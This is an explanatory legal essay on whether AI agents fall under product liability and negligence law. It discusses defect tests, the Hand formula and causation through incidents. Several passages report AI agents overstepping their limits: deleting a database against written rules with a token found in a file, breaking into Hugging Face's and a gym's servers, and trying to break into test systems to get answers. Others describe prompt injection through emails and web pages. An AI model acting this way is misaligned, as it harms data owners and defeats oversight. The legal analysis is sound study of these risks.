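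A custom-built agent is the least likely to count as a product. Sharkey gives the example of an agent trained further on one law firm's past work to imitate the firm's style, which she thinks may look more like a service. If a court agreed, the firm would still have its contract, but a stranger harmed by the agent would have no contract and would lose a product claim because the firm chose a custom-built agent. The stranger might still sue the developer of the underlying model, which many customers share. Sharkey notes that courts apply strict liability to component suppliers as well as to makers of finished goods, although the stranger would have to show that the model itself was defective.

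### Should the label depend on policy?

Sharkey, a law professor at New York University, thinks courts should focus mainly on whether the developer mass-produces the system and whether it exposes people to widespread harm, rather than on whether software is tangible. The Restatement tells judges to consider the purposes of strict liability when its definition of a product gives no clear answer. Courts have adapted product law to new technology before. In *MacPherson v. Buick* (1916), New York's highest court let a driver sue a carmaker with which he had no contract. Decades later, judges created strict product liability for mass-produced goods made in ways that buyers didn't understand.

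She also values the information that lawsuits produce. Developers know far more about their systems than regulators do, and the threat of liability gives them a reason to keep testing after release, as it does for drug companies. Finally, classifying software as a product puts the cost of harm on whoever can prevent it most cheaply. The Florida court in *Brookes* reasoned similarly, saying that Lyft was in the best position to control the risks of its own app.

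Judge Kuhl's point about static things is a real obstacle to treating AI models as products, because a model's behaviour varies from prompt to prompt and often varies even when the same prompt is repeated. Sharkey answers that product law already copes with changing risks, through duties to warn after a sale and to keep testing. Those duties work for a drug whose side effects emerge slowly, but it is less clear how they would work for an agent that takes a different course of action each time.

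Free speech is a stronger objection to her view of chatbots. The courts in *Winter* and *Rodgers* refused to allow strict liability for ideas, and the same reasoning would cover a chatbot's answers if they are ideas. Mass production does not set chatbots apart, because publishers mass-produce books too.

The results of Sharkey's test would also be hard to predict. A company wants to know before release which rules apply, but under her approach a judge would decide that afterwards by assessing how dangerous the technology is. Treating software as a product may also help victims less than it seems, since most courts judge design claims much as they judge negligence. Victims could still focus on the system instead of reconstructing the developer's decisions, and they could sue sellers and component suppliers as well as the developer. Those are good reasons to treat mass-market software as a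 product, though Sharkey does not take the argument as far for custom systems.

### Would an agent fit more easily than a chatbot?

In nearly all the AI cases so far, someone read what a chatbot wrote and then acted on it or was harmed because of it. The defendant can therefore argue that the harm came from ideas, and that a person's own decision came between the software and the injury. Both arguments are much weaker when an agent deletes a database by issuing a command, which is also text but which nobody reads for its ideas.

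This puts agents closer to *Brookes* than to *Winter*. The pedestrian in *Brookes* was not hurt by anything Lyft's app expressed, whereas the guide in *Winter* only gave information to readers, who picked the mushrooms themselves. The passing remark in *Winter* about software that fails to produce the intended result also describes an agent that destroys the files it was meant to sort. Strict liability could protect bystanders too, since Florida's highest court extended it to foreseeable bystanders in 1976.

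The service exception is also weaker for AI agents, because it protects human judgement and no employee of the developer judges each step an agent takes. If a service is "direct human action", an agent that works alone is not providing one. A defendant could argue that the agent does the work of a travel agent or bookkeeper, and that customers pay for that work rather than for a copy of a program. This argument has some force where the supplier runs the agent and sells results. But accepting it would give software a protection that courts designed for professionals, even though there would be no professional whose care a victim could challenge.

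An agent could still fail to qualify as a product in states whose statutes require a tangible object. The Restatement's definition also requires commercial distribution. PocketOS's coding tool meets that requirement, but the OpenAI research model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face does not, because OpenAI had never sold or released it. Even if a court calls an agent a product, product liability covers only certain kinds of loss, and deleted data may not count as damaged property.

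## Can an agent be shown to be defective, and was it ever sold?

If a court accepts that an AI agent is a product, the victim must still prove that the agent was defective when a business sold or distributed it, and that the defect caused the harm. CALI's *Product Liability Based on Dangerous or Defective Condition*, a chapter in a law-school casebook, lists three kinds of defect that courts widely recognize: manufacturing, design and warning defects. Under a separate rule, the malfunction doctrine, a victim can sometimes win without identifying the specific defect. Judges developed these rules for physical objects, and each is hard to apply to a trained model.

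### Manufacturing defects and training data

Under the Third Restatement, a product has a manufacturing defect when it "departs from its intended design". The victim compares the item that failed with the one the company meant to make.

Copies of the same version of an agent rarely differ in their dangerous tendencies, because each customer gets the same parameters, the numbers set in training that determine the model's output. Ramakrishnan concludes in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that even egregious behaviour by a model is probably not a manufacturing defect, because the term usually refers to a flaw in one item, not in a whole product line.

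Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, suggests a way round this by distinguishing two views of what the product is. On the broad view, it includes the training process as well as the finished model, so the choice of training data is part of the design. On the narrow view, the product is only the finished parameters and the calculations they perform. Training data is then a raw material, and bad data is like contaminated metal in a car part, which already counts as a manufacturing defect. Herbosch thinks the choice between the two views may depend on whether the developer or the deployer did most of the training.

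The proposal works best where the developer did not get the data it had specified. If a supplier delivers medical records with the wrong diagnoses attached, a jury can compare the records with the order, as it would with a batch of steel. But a developer may use exactly the data it wanted and still produce a model that behaves in ways nobody wanted. That model has no blueprint to depart from, because nobody specified its parameters in advance. If a court treated the developer's intended behaviour as the blueprint, the developer would be strictly liable for nearly everything, because almost every harmful act departs from what it intended.

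Herbosch might accept much of that result, since he thinks developers should normally pay for the harm their agents cause. He would also consider treating inadequate training in general as a manufacturing defect. But a jury cannot tell whether training was inadequate without weighing the cost of more training against the risk, which is very close to the design-defect test he wants to avoid. The victim would also have to trace one bad command to some part of an enormous dataset. Herbosch acknowledges that no established case law treats training data this way. A legislature that wanted strict liability could enact it without reclassifying the data.

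### Design defects

Under the Restatement, a design is defective if a "reasonable alternative design" would have reduced the foreseeable risks and its absence leaves the product "not reasonably safe". Courts have not widely adopted this demanding test, according to Sharkey. Most use some form of risk-utility test, in which the jury weighs the design's benefits against its risks.

California's standard jury instruction on risk and utility, which Ramakrishnan quotes, is more generous to victims. The victim proves that the defendant made, distributed or sold the product, that she suffered harm, and that the design was a substantial factor in causing it. The defendant then loses unless it proves that the benefits of the design outweigh the risks. Jurors consider:

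- how serious the harm could be
- how likely it was
- whether a safer design was feasible at the time of manufacture
- what the safer design would have cost
- what disadvantages it would have had.

It is hard to show that behaviour a model learned in training is defective. In an ordinary program, an expert can point to the faulty line and write a better one. The developer of an AI model sets up an automated search, which adjusts the parameters by trial and error until the output fits the training data. Ramakrishnan calls the parameters "discovered rather than designed". No expert can pick out one of them and propose a safer number, so the victim has to propose a different way of training or testing the model and show that it would have prevented this particular harm. In Herbosch's example of a self-driving car crash, the victim would need to show that the developer should have anticipated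 and tested for that kind of crash, although the possible crashes are almost unlimited.

Defects are easier to show in agents in one respect, because agents act through tools. A model cannot delete a database until someone connects it to a command line and gives it a working password or leaves one within its reach. People design those connections in the ordinary sense, and an expert can propose safer ones. The agent could ask for approval before an irreversible command, use only the passwords issued for its current task, or run behind a filter that blocks known attack methods. Herbosch counts interfaces that make human oversight easier among the more feasible alternative designs. Ramakrishnan accepts that a model's system prompt, the standing instructions its developer writes, is also part of its design.

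The developer would reply that customers pay for autonomy and that each request for approval reduces it. People who see too many warnings also stop reading them, which Herbosch calls "alert fatigue". Both are good arguments against requiring approval for every step, but they are much weaker against requiring it for the few steps that nobody can undo, since the delay lasts seconds and the loss may be permanent.

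A developer might also show that its agent makes fewer mistakes than the employees it replaced. Herbosch considers that comparison relevant but not decisive. He would also let it count against developers, because where people already do a job adequately, the jury could consider leaving out the AI as an alternative design. The developer would answer that a product without the agent's speed or low cost is not a real substitute.

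### What users and strangers expect

Some courts use the consumer-expectations test, either alone or alongside the risk-utility test. Under this test, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would reasonably expect. It is stricter on defendants than the risk-utility test because the victim does not have to show carelessness or propose a better design.

Herbosch doubts that anyone can say what an ordinary consumer expects from a system that everyone knows to be imperfect. This is a problem when an agent gives wrong answers or does clumsy work, but it matters less when the agent does something no buyer would expect, such as ignoring a written instruction not to delete files. Still, a developer can lower expectations by advertising its agent's limits, and a business customer who has read about earlier accidents will expect less than a newcomer.

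The test is worse for strangers, who have no expectations of the product. Ramakrishnan cites a 1998 case in which a third party had turned fertilizer into a weapon and a victim sued the manufacturer. A federal appeals court rejected the claim because the victim could not show that the fertilizer was less safe than a farmer would expect. By the same reasoning, if an agent damaged a company's server, the company could lose its suit because the agent was as safe as its owner expected. European product law has long avoided this problem by referring to the safety that "a person is entitled to expect", whether or not that person is the buyer.

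### Warnings

According to Herbosch, developers should warn the people who use an agent or oversee its deployment about foreseeable risks, but do not have to warn the person it harms. Similarly, a drug company may be able to warn the doctor instead of the patient. A developer could therefore defeat a stranger's failure-to-warn claim with a notice the stranger never saw.

The notice would have to be specific. A deployer who is told only that AI can make mistakes does not learn that an agent may use any password it finds, or that a single command can erase the backups. Herbosch doubts that developers can fully explain the risks of a complex system, and says that excessive warnings make people less vigilant. A warning also does not defeat a design claim, because the Restatement treats inadequate warnings and defective design as separate defects. If a simple approval step would have prevented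 the loss, the victim can still argue that the developer should have built it in.

### Inferring a defect from the failure

Victims who cannot identify a flaw may be able to use the malfunction doctrine in section 3 of the Restatement. It lets a jury infer a defect when the accident was "of a kind that ordinarily occurs as a result of product defect" and was not caused solely by something other than a defect. The victim still has to prove that the defect caused a loss.

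The Third Circuit's *Coates v. Ford Motor Company* (2026) lists the evidence that courts accept:

- the malfunction itself
- expert testimony on possible causes
- how soon the product failed after the victim got it
- similar accidents with the same product
- the elimination of other causes
- proof that such accidents do not happen without a manufacturing defect.

An outrageous act by an agent should satisfy the first part of the rule. If a user asks an agent to file invoices and it breaks into a supplier's server, that is not normal performance. Ramakrishnan thinks conduct this bad is strong evidence that the developer skipped a test that would have revealed the danger or released the model despite knowing about the danger. He would allow a similar inference in negligence claims.

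Ordinary mistakes are harder to bring under the malfunction theory. *A Bridge Too Far* (2021), a note by the law firm Faegre Drinker, describes a case in which the court rejected the theory because the failure was a known risk of the product. Developers already tell customers that agents make errors, and Herbosch stresses that an occasional wrong output does not prove a defect. The theory would therefore help the victim of a bizarre act more than the victim of a common mistake, even if both lost the same amount.

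The victim must also account for other possible causes, such as a vague instruction, a password the agent was given but did not need, or a malicious message it read on a website. A log of the agent's actions can show many of these, which is an advantage over most physical accidents if the victim can get the log.

*Coates* creates a further obstacle. Millentine Coates said that the airbags in her 2002 Ford Explorer went off spontaneously on a highway in the US Virgin Islands in 2016, and that she then crashed into a hillside. The airbag control module had recorded neither the deployment nor the crash. Her expert recommended taking it apart, but nobody did. On 31 August 2026 the court ruled that she could not use the malfunction doctrine, because the module was still available for inspection. It also found her evidence of a defect dating from the original sale speculative. The car had had three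 owners, a replacement engine and repairs to its wiring.

The court noted that other courts disagree about whether a victim can use the doctrine when the product is still available. This matters for agents because a model is normally still available after the accident, and its developer can run it again. But a model's parameters seldom show why it chose a particular command, whereas an expert who finds a broken circuit in an airbag module has found the defect. The victim also needs the developer's cooperation or a court order to examine the parameters.

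A court that follows *Coates* would probably expect the victim to test the model instead. Repeated runs can be useful evidence. When Anthropic reran one of its break-in cases, the model usually continued the attack, which suggests a stable tendency rather than an accident. If the supplier has retired the version that did the damage and kept no copy, the victim can argue that the product is lost.

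States also differ on the doctrine itself. In the Texas case *Ford Motor Company v. Jack Ridgway and Linda Ridgway*, Justice Hecht accepted that circumstantial evidence can sometimes prove a defect but wrote that section 3 does not accurately state Texas law.

### Updates and changes by users

The victim has to show that the defect existed at the time of sale or distribution. A car has a single sale date, but the supplier of a hosted agent may change the model, the standing instructions and the tools many times during one subscription. A court could sensibly treat each version as a new distribution and examine the one that was running when the harm occurred. Suppliers would then be liable for a faulty update just as they would for a faulty first release.

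A supplier's failure to update is harder to classify. Sharkey relies on the duty to warn after a sale, which applies under section 10 of the Restatement if the seller knows, or should know, that its product poses a substantial risk. A supplier that learns from one customer's accident that its agent can erase backups would have good reason to tell the others. If it hosts the agent, it can do so more cheaply than a carmaker can run a recall, because it already has a connection to every user.

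Customers also change agents by writing their own rules, adding tools and handing over passwords, and some train the model further on their own data. Herbosch warns that this further training may make it difficult or impossible to prove that a defect existed at the time of sale. Sharkey is more optimistic, citing a Supreme Court case in which a company sold turbines without asbestos parts and another company's asbestos gaskets were added later. The Court held that the turbine maker could still be responsible for failing to warn. Sharkey concludes that a maker can be liable for risks from later changes that it had reason to expect.

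On that reasoning, a developer could not treat an ordinary connection to a customer's database as an unforeseeable alteration, because agents are sold to be connected to things. The developer would have a stronger argument if a user hacked the software to defeat a safeguard. A user who turns off approvals with a switch the developer provided falls between these cases. The developer plainly expected some people to use the switch, so the argument would probably be about whether it should have offered one for irreversible commands.

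### Models that nobody sold

Everything so far assumes a sale or some other commercial distribution. Ramakrishnan objects to relying on product liability mainly because many dangerous uses of AI involve neither. An employee might steal a model from badly protected storage and use it to kill people. A foreign government might intercept a model on its way to a classified safety test. In both cases the developer may have been careless, but it has not put a product on the market. Transfers to governments already happen. OpenAI representatives with an armed escort have taken a model to Los Alamos National Laboratory in locked metal briefcases.

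Ramakrishnan applies the same reasoning to a developer that gives a trusted outsider private access for testing. Product liability therefore probably wouldn't cover the models that entered real companies' systems during tests by the security firm Irregular. He thinks it also doesn't cover free releases made without a commercial motive, but arguably covers those made with one.

The largest gap in product liability is internal deployment. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer that uses an unreleased model as a sales agent on public message boards, where it promotes the company's other chatbots. The agent confirms a mentally ill man's delusions about his brother, and the man attacks the brother. The developer made the model and profits from its work but never sold or distributed it, so the brother has no product liability claim. He could still sue for negligence.

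Courts might try to extend the rule, as some already have to cover leased goods. Ramakrishnan replies that the defendants in those cases all belonged to a commercial chain of distribution. He also worries that if product liability covered non-commercial releases, a hobbyist who put a free model into a small application could become liable along with the model's developer, because product liability applies to everyone in the chain. Courts could make an exception for the hobbyist, but each exception would make the law less predictable.

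That is a good reason not to extend product liability to every free release, but a weaker reason to exclude internal deployment, where the model never leaves the company and there is no hobbyist to protect. A legislature could cover a developer's business use of its own agents without changing the rules for anyone downstream. The Restatement's requirement of a sale or distribution is still the obstacle for a court.

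### The finished product and the work behind it

Ramakrishnan also argues that product liability can focus a jury on the wrong things. California's design instruction concerns the risks, benefits and alternatives of a finished design. Under the state's negligence instruction, jurors decide "how a reasonably careful person would have acted". The two instructions lead to the same evidence for many accidents, but not all.

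If a system prompt tells a model to please its users at any cost, the complaint fits the jury instruction on design defects well. If the prompt was sensible but the developer tested too little and missed a dangerous tendency, jurors told to consider "an alternative design" are in effect deciding how much testing was enough.

Other complaints concern the developer's conduct rather than the model. Its staff might overlook signs that a customer was preparing an attack, or the company might give a powerful model to someone obviously unfit to use it. A different design would not have solved either problem. Ramakrishnan adds the case of a separate model that monitors for misuse and fails to detect it. Whether that model is part of the product the customer bought could depend on technical details unrelated to fault.

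Many states let a victim claim negligence as well as a product defect, but Ramakrishnan warns that the product claim may then damage the negligence claim. In a 1998 case about the Chevrolet Blazer, a California appeals court held that General Motors could not have been negligent if the car's design was not defective. That ruling concerned negligent design, so a victim could try to argue that it does not cover careless monitoring or careless choice of customers. Lawyers who bring both claims would be wise to explain the difference to the jury from the start.

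Sharkey (2024), in *A Products Liability Framework for AI*, argues that a developer's choices, from cleaning its data to testing its models, can serve as evidence in a product claim. Ramakrishnan agrees but thinks the framework will sometimes distort the importance of these choices. Sharkey's argument is largely convincing on testing, because proof that a developer skipped an obvious test helps show that the risk was foreseeable and that a safer version was feasible, both of which matter under the design test.

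Her answer does not help with monitoring and access, since evidence that staff were inattentive does not make the model itself defective. She may not need it to, because Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Untangling AI Liability*, favour different liability rules for different AI harms, with negligence for some.

When a claim focuses on the product, victims do not have to reconstruct the developer's decisions, because an expert can run the agent and show that it erases files without asking.

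### PocketOS and Hugging Face compared

The deletion of PocketOS's database and the intrusion at Hugging Face produce very different results under these rules.

| Question | PocketOS | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Was there a sale? | Yes, of a coding tool that ran on a Claude model | No, OpenAI was using its models itself |
| Manufacturing defect? | No sign that this copy differed from others | No sign of one |
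| Safer design? | Approval before irreversible commands | Mainly a better-contained test, not a better model |
| Consumer expectations? | That the tool would obey written safety rules | No consumer was involved |
| Adequate warning? | Depends on what the suppliers said about deletion | No buyer to warn |
| Inference from malfunction? | Possible, but errors are a known risk | Plausible for the act, but unavailable without a sale |

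PocketOS's best claim is for defective design. Its agent sent a destructive command that nobody at the company had approved, and an approval step would have cost little to add. In California, the suppliers would have to justify leaving it out. They would point to the access token that the agent found in an unrelated file, and to a hosting service where one command could also remove the backups. Those facts might reduce the suppliers' share of the blame, but a jury could still find that the tool's design was a substantial factor in the harm.

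PocketOS could also argue that a customer who writes safety rules expects the tool to follow them. An argument under the malfunction doctrine is less certain to succeed, because there are other possible causes and such errors are widely known. The car rental businesses that relied on PocketOS would have a harder time arguing from consumer expectations, because they had not bought the tool. All these claims depend on whether product liability covers lost data.

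Hugging Face would lose at the first step. A small part of the attack came from GPT-5.6 Sol rather than from OpenAI's unreleased research model, but this probably makes no difference. Even if customers could buy GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI still held the copies that attacked Hugging Face, much as a carmaker still holds a car that crashes while its engineers are testing it.

The defect claim would be awkward even if the court ignored the missing sale. OpenAI was deliberately testing its models' ability to hack, without some of the usual safeguards. The strongest criticism is that it contained the test badly and let it resume in July after warning signs. Those were decisions by people, and they don't fit well into a claim about the model's design.

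If a customer had bought the same agent and it had broken into the same servers, Hugging Face could at least have claimed that the product was defective. Because OpenAI kept the research model for itself, Hugging Face would need to prove negligence instead.

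## Does negligence cover behaviour that no one chose or predicted?

Negligence requires neither a product nor a sale, so it remains available to victims such as Hugging Face. Ramakrishnan considers it the only form of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers today. Legal experts in the Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* expect civil suits against AI companies to depend on negligence.

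Negligence can cover such behaviour, but the victim has to show that someone's earlier decision was careless and led to the harm. When an agent breaks into a stranger's server after working on its own for twenty hours, no person has just done anything careless, so a court would look at how much people tested the model beforehand, which passwords they gave it and whether they carried on after a warning.

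### Who has to take care, and for whom

If a judge decides that the defendant owed the victim no duty of care, the claim fails before a jury hears it. In *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad* (1928), a railway guard accidentally caused a package of fireworks to fall and explode, injuring Helen Palsgraf some distance away. New York's highest court held that the railway owed her no duty because nobody could have foreseen danger to her. A dissenting judge thought that people owe care to everyone and a jury should decide whether an injury was too remote.

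States still disagree about how foreseeability affects whether a defendant owes a duty of care, as Abungu (2026) explains in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*. Most states give it some role in deciding duty. Courts in Arizona and Wisconsin leave foreseeability to the jury. Iowa and Nebraska presume a duty unless a strong policy reason weighs against it, while New York judges examine the facts of each case.

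The New York approach helps developers. Abungu imagines a hospital agent that wrongly gives a critical heart patient a low priority for surgery, and the patient dies. The developer could argue that nobody would have predicted this particular scheduling error, and the judge might end the case there. Abungu wants judges to accept that agents can foreseeably injure people through misuse, malfunction or misalignment (behaviour that conflicts with what people intended), and to leave the details to the jury. That seems right for personal injury, but the proposal covers nothing else, and most of the harm from agents' actions so far has been to data, computers and money.

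Developers, deployers and users can all owe a duty, but they don't all owe the same care. *Acting with AI* (2026) emphasizes five factors that already matter in tort law: control, authorization, reliance, foreseeability and how far the agent departed from its task. The developer controls the training and the built-in safeguards. The deployer usually controls the agent's passwords and connections, and knows whose data is at stake. An ordinary user controls little beyond the request, and knows less about how the agent might go wrong. The danger also extends to people whose records a deployer holds, so a company whose agent can copy a customer database can easily foresee harm to those customers.

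For policy reasons, judges sometimes refuse to recognize a duty even when harm is foreseeable. Ramakrishnan notes that car dealers have no duty to check whether their customers have valid driving licences, although some of those customers will cause crashes. He imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a novice learns to steal from a crypto wallet, and doubts that the developer should be liable merely for releasing it. A court that agreed with him could still find a duty where an agent itself carried out the theft.

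### The kind of harm and the exact event

The jury considers foreseeability when it decides whether the defendant was careless, and again when it decides whether the harm was too remote. In most states, the jury can find the defendant careless even if the exact injury was not foreseeable. Abungu borrows an example in which two friends drink the same amount and drive home. One hits a mailbox, and the other hits a parked car and kills two teenagers. They were equally careless because they exposed other people to the same range of dangers.

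Remoteness, which lawyers call proximate cause, depends more on what happened to the particular victim. One Connecticut court asked whether the injury was "of the same general nature as the foreseeable risk". An odd sequence of events does not always defeat a claim. In an old railway case, a collision sent an engine careering round a circular track into a second crash that injured a passenger, and the court held that the injury was foreseeable.

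Suppose an agent told to free up storage deletes a client's archive. Perhaps nobody imagined that it would treat the archive as clutter, but losing valuable data is an obvious danger of giving software the power to delete, so a jury could find the general kind of harm foreseeable. The same reasoning applies to the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI may not have expected its agents to organize themselves through a message board, but intrusion into other people's computers is an obvious danger of testing how well agents can hack. In May 2024, van der Merwe and colleagues described a hypothetical case in which researchers prompt a model to write a computer worm, which escapes the test environment and damages machines around the world. They thought the developer could plausibly be liable.

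The Australian booking case is harder, because few people would expect a personal assistant to attack a gym's website. But the class was sold out when the user told the agent to get him in, according to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*. He might have expected it to join a waiting list, but he could also have wondered what else it would try.

Much therefore depends on how the lawyers describe the risk. Victims will describe it broadly, as unauthorized access or loss of data, while developers will describe the precise chain of events. Lior (2024) notes in *Holding AI Accountable* that AI companies often say they cannot know how a system reached a harmful decision.

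Abungu replies that this ignorance results from the developers' own choices. They use complex models because those perform better than models that people can inspect, and they train them by rewarding results instead of specifying each step. Abungu argues that they should not benefit from unpredictability that they accepted in exchange for performance. This is persuasive as a point about fairness, but Abungu's more transparent alternatives, such as decision trees, could not do the work of a general-purpose agent, so developers had to choose between building an opaque agent and not building one.

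A court may not need to understand how the model works. Ramakrishnan points out that in cases about car design, courts look at the manufacturer's policies, its decision to release the car and the accident rate. Courts also decide claims against employers for poor supervision without examining the employee's brain.

Jurors must judge a defendant by what it knew or should have known at the time, so each disclosed incident makes it harder for the next defendant to claim surprise. *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (Porcaro, 2026), written less than two weeks after Hugging Face announced the intrusion, already listed several incidents. The UK's AI Security Institute had just reported that a model tried to break into the institute's own test systems to find answers to an impossible task. In November 2025, Anthropic had disclosed that state-sponsored hackers used Claude to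 try to compromise US government systems. By September 2026, four leading developers had confirmed that their models entered outside organizations' systems during tests. A developer whose test agents reach the internet in 2027 will have little chance of convincing a jury that a break-in was unforeseeable.

A company's private knowledge also counts against it. OpenAI staff saw an agent reaching the internet in late May, so the company has less excuse for what happened in July than a competitor that had seen nothing similar. Monroy warns in *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility* that jurors may treat unexpected conduct by an AI system as foreseeable, and as evidence of weak safeguards. Some of that judgment would be hindsight, which courts try to keep out of the decision.

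### Putting numbers on carelessness

Almost any power given to an agent carries some foreseeable danger, so the victim must also show that a careful company would have done more about it. Under the Learned Hand test, from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a company is careless if it omits a precaution whose burden (B) is less than the probability of harm without it (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L).

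In a hypothetical case, a company lets an agent manage its customers' records. An employee could confirm each deletion before it happens, which would cost $20,000 a year in staff time. Without that step, there is a 1 per cent chance each year that the agent will cause a $5 million loss.

B = $20,000

P × L = 0.01 × $5,000,000 = $50,000

The precaution costs less than the expected loss, so leaving it out is careless. The break-even point is a probability of 0.4 per cent. Other invented figures change the answer:

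| Change to the example | B | P × L | Careless to leave it out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $20,000 | $50,000 | Yes |
| The chance of a loss is 0.2 per cent | $20,000 | $10,000 | No |
| The possible loss is $1 million | $20,000 | $10,000 | No |
| Staff must confirm every command, not only deletions | $400,000 | $50,000 | No |
| Reported accidents raise the estimated chance to 3 per cent | $20,000 | $150,000 | Yes |
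| Busy staff miss half of the bad deletions | $20,000 | $25,000 | Yes, but only just |

In the last row, the confirmation step removes half of the risk, so only that half counts as its benefit. If staff approved deletions with so little checking that they stopped fewer than 40 per cent of the bad ones, the step would not be worth its cost.

L also includes losses to other people. If $4 million of the $5 million falls on the company's customers and the company considers only its own $1 million, it will value the risk at $10,000 a year and skip the confirmation step. A jury applying the test would normally count the customers' losses too, if they are of a kind that tort law compensates.

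The calculation is different again for the developer, which can build the step once for all its customers. If that costs $500,000 a year and the developer has 1,000 customers, the cost is $500 each, so the step would be worth including even if the average customer's expected loss were only $1,000. A developer may therefore be careless to leave out a safeguard that a small deployer could not reasonably have built for itself.

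The weak point of the Hand formula is P, the probability of harm, because nobody has reliable failure rates for new kinds of behaviour. Test results and reported accidents help, but they often support only a rough guess. Jurors don't usually do the arithmetic, because they are told only to consider what a reasonably careful person would have done.

### Where the standard of care comes from

Jurors deciding whether a company was careful usually hear about what other companies do. Departing from an industry's safety customs is strong evidence of negligence, but the customs for AI agents are still forming. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that a victim would have to show carelessness in testing, release, monitoring or safeguards, which is harder while few norms are settled. Calo still expects negligence law to push companies towards better testing and controls,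 as it has in computer security.

Following custom is not a complete defence. Abungu cites rulings that an industry's usual practice can fall short of reasonable care, including *Trimarco v. Klein*, a 1982 New York case about a glass shower door. Even if every developer sold agents that could erase backups without approval, a jury could find them all careless.

Developers also supply evidence by publishing safety frameworks, which describe the dangers they test for and how they will respond. If a developer promised to isolate its hacking tests and then connected one to the internet, the victim could use that promise as a benchmark. Vague frameworks are less useful to victims, which gives developers' lawyers a reason to keep them vague. For deployers, ordinary computer-security practice already offers benchmarks, such as giving each program only the access it needs and keeping backups out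 of its reach. Monroy advises deployers to document their controls even for systems that may exceed intended limits.

According to van der Merwe and colleagues, courts often treat violating a safety statute as strong or even conclusive evidence of negligence if the statute was meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. Complying with the statute is usually necessary but not sufficient to show reasonable care. California and New York now require the largest AI developers to disclose their safety protocols. Ramakrishnan notes that California's definition of catastrophic risk includes a model that, without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be theft or extortion if a human did it. New York's law has a similar provision.

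Legislators wrote those definitions in 2025, before the break-ins came to light, so a victim could use them to show that the danger was foreseeable. The victim would find it harder to rely on a violation of either law, because both concern catastrophic or critical harm, and a defendant would argue that the legislature was not trying to protect one company's server.

### Would more care have prevented the harm?

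The victim must prove factual cause, meaning that the harm would not have happened without the defendant's carelessness. Showing that the defendant's agent did the damage is not enough. If the complaint is that the developer skipped a safety test, the victim must show that the test would have revealed the problem and that the developer would have acted on the result.

Weil argues for strict liability partly because the opacity of AI models makes it too difficult to prove that carelessness caused the harm. Ramakrishnan answers that courts often relax this requirement when the carelessness is clear. When a manufacturer fails to warn of a danger, many courts presume that the victim would have heeded the warning. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), the Second Circuit held that if conduct is careless because it increases the chance of a certain kind of accident, and that kind of accident follows,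 a jury may infer that the conduct caused it. In a 1962 case, a ship's captain did not try to rescue a sailor last seen more than five hours before anyone noticed he was missing. The court ordered full damages even though nobody could prove that a search would have saved him.

These cases would help Hugging Face if it could show that OpenAI ignored clear warnings. They would help a victim less if the evidence of both carelessness and causation was weak, because judges relax the rules on causation when there is strong proof of fault.

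Causation is often easier to prove when the victim complains that the deployer gave an agent too much access or did not require approval for its actions. An agent could not have used a password if the deployer had not left it within reach. If the agent deleted a database without asking, the victim needs to show only that a person would have refused permission. The defendant might answer that its staff approved every request, but that would be awkward to tell a jury.

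Missing records can also help the victim. Abungu cites cases in which courts shifted the burden of proof to the defendant because its conduct had deprived the victim of evidence. In one, *Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1970), a father and son drowned in a hotel pool that had no lifeguard to witness what happened. A deployer that kept no log of its agent's actions could face a similar ruling.

A user's request is nearly always a factual cause of what the agent does next, because the agent would not have started without it, but that does not make the request careless. If several parties' carelessness contributed to the harm, courts can divide the fault among them.

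### Does the agent's own decision break the chain?

A careless defendant can escape liability if something unforeseeable, which lawyers call an intervening cause, came between its conduct and the harm. Abungu reports that some scholars think an AI system's unpredictable actions will often count as intervening causes.

A company cannot, as a general rule, escape liability by arguing that its agent acted on its own. If the company was careless because the agent might do something harmful, the harmful act is the danger it should have guarded against. Similarly, a farmer who leaves a gate open cannot avoid liability by arguing that the bull chose to walk through it. A California statute also bars defendants from arguing that an AI system acted autonomously. The defence is stronger when the harm is unrelated to the risk that made the conduct careless. For example, a company might carelessly let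 an agent edit its public website, and the agent might injure someone through an unrelated machine that nobody knew it could reach.

An attacker can also manipulate an agent by hiding an instruction in an email or web page, which the agent may follow as if it came from the user. Van der Merwe and colleagues explain that under the modern approach, a third party's misuse breaks the chain of causation only if it was unforeseeable. The attacker's crime therefore does not by itself excuse the company. Agents in the *Agents of Chaos* experiment obeyed people who were not their owners, so a deployer that lets an agent read strangers' emails and send out customer records will struggle to argue that such an attack was unforeseeable. It would have a better defence if the attack exploited a flaw that no expert had noticed.

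The same test applies when users deliberately set an agent to do harm. AI companies' warnings about misuse make it easier to show that such harm was foreseeable. But van der Merwe and colleagues expect states to differ, as they have over whether gun manufacturers are liable for mass shootings. Some courts protected the manufacturers partly because they thought liability would be bad for society.

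A deployer's mistakes can also relieve the developer of liability. Ramakrishnan imagines a university that carelessly trains a developer's model further for medical diagnosis, and a patient is then misdiagnosed. The university may be liable, but he thinks the developer should not be unless it had reason to expect carelessness. A developer that sells an agent with unlimited access on by default would have a weaker defence, since it can expect many customers to leave it on.

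### Failures that no known precaution would have prevented

Weil thinks that negligence misses an important group of cases. In a July 2026 manuscript, which Ramakrishnan quotes, he argues that courts consider only whether a defendant should have taken some further precaution, not whether it should have engaged in the activity at all. Driving is the standard example. A truck driver who takes a longer route because it is prettier puts more pedestrians at risk, but hardly any judge would let a jury find that choice negligent.

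Weil argues that some AI failures come from "emergent behaviors that current science cannot predict or prevent". These are behaviours that appear during training without anyone intending them. Weil concludes that "negligence doctrine has no purchase" if no known precaution would have stopped the failure. A post from the Institute for Law and AI similarly predicts that courts will ask whether a company used well-established safety practices, but not whether it was reasonable to build such a system when so little was known about controlling it.

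Ramakrishnan replies that releasing a dangerous system can itself be careless. He cites *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), in which Pennsylvania's highest court said that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. He also cites *Bolton v. Stone* (1951), an English case about a woman hit by a cricket ball outside the ground. One of the judges, Lord Reid, wrote that if people could not play cricket there without creating a substantial risk, they should not play there at all.

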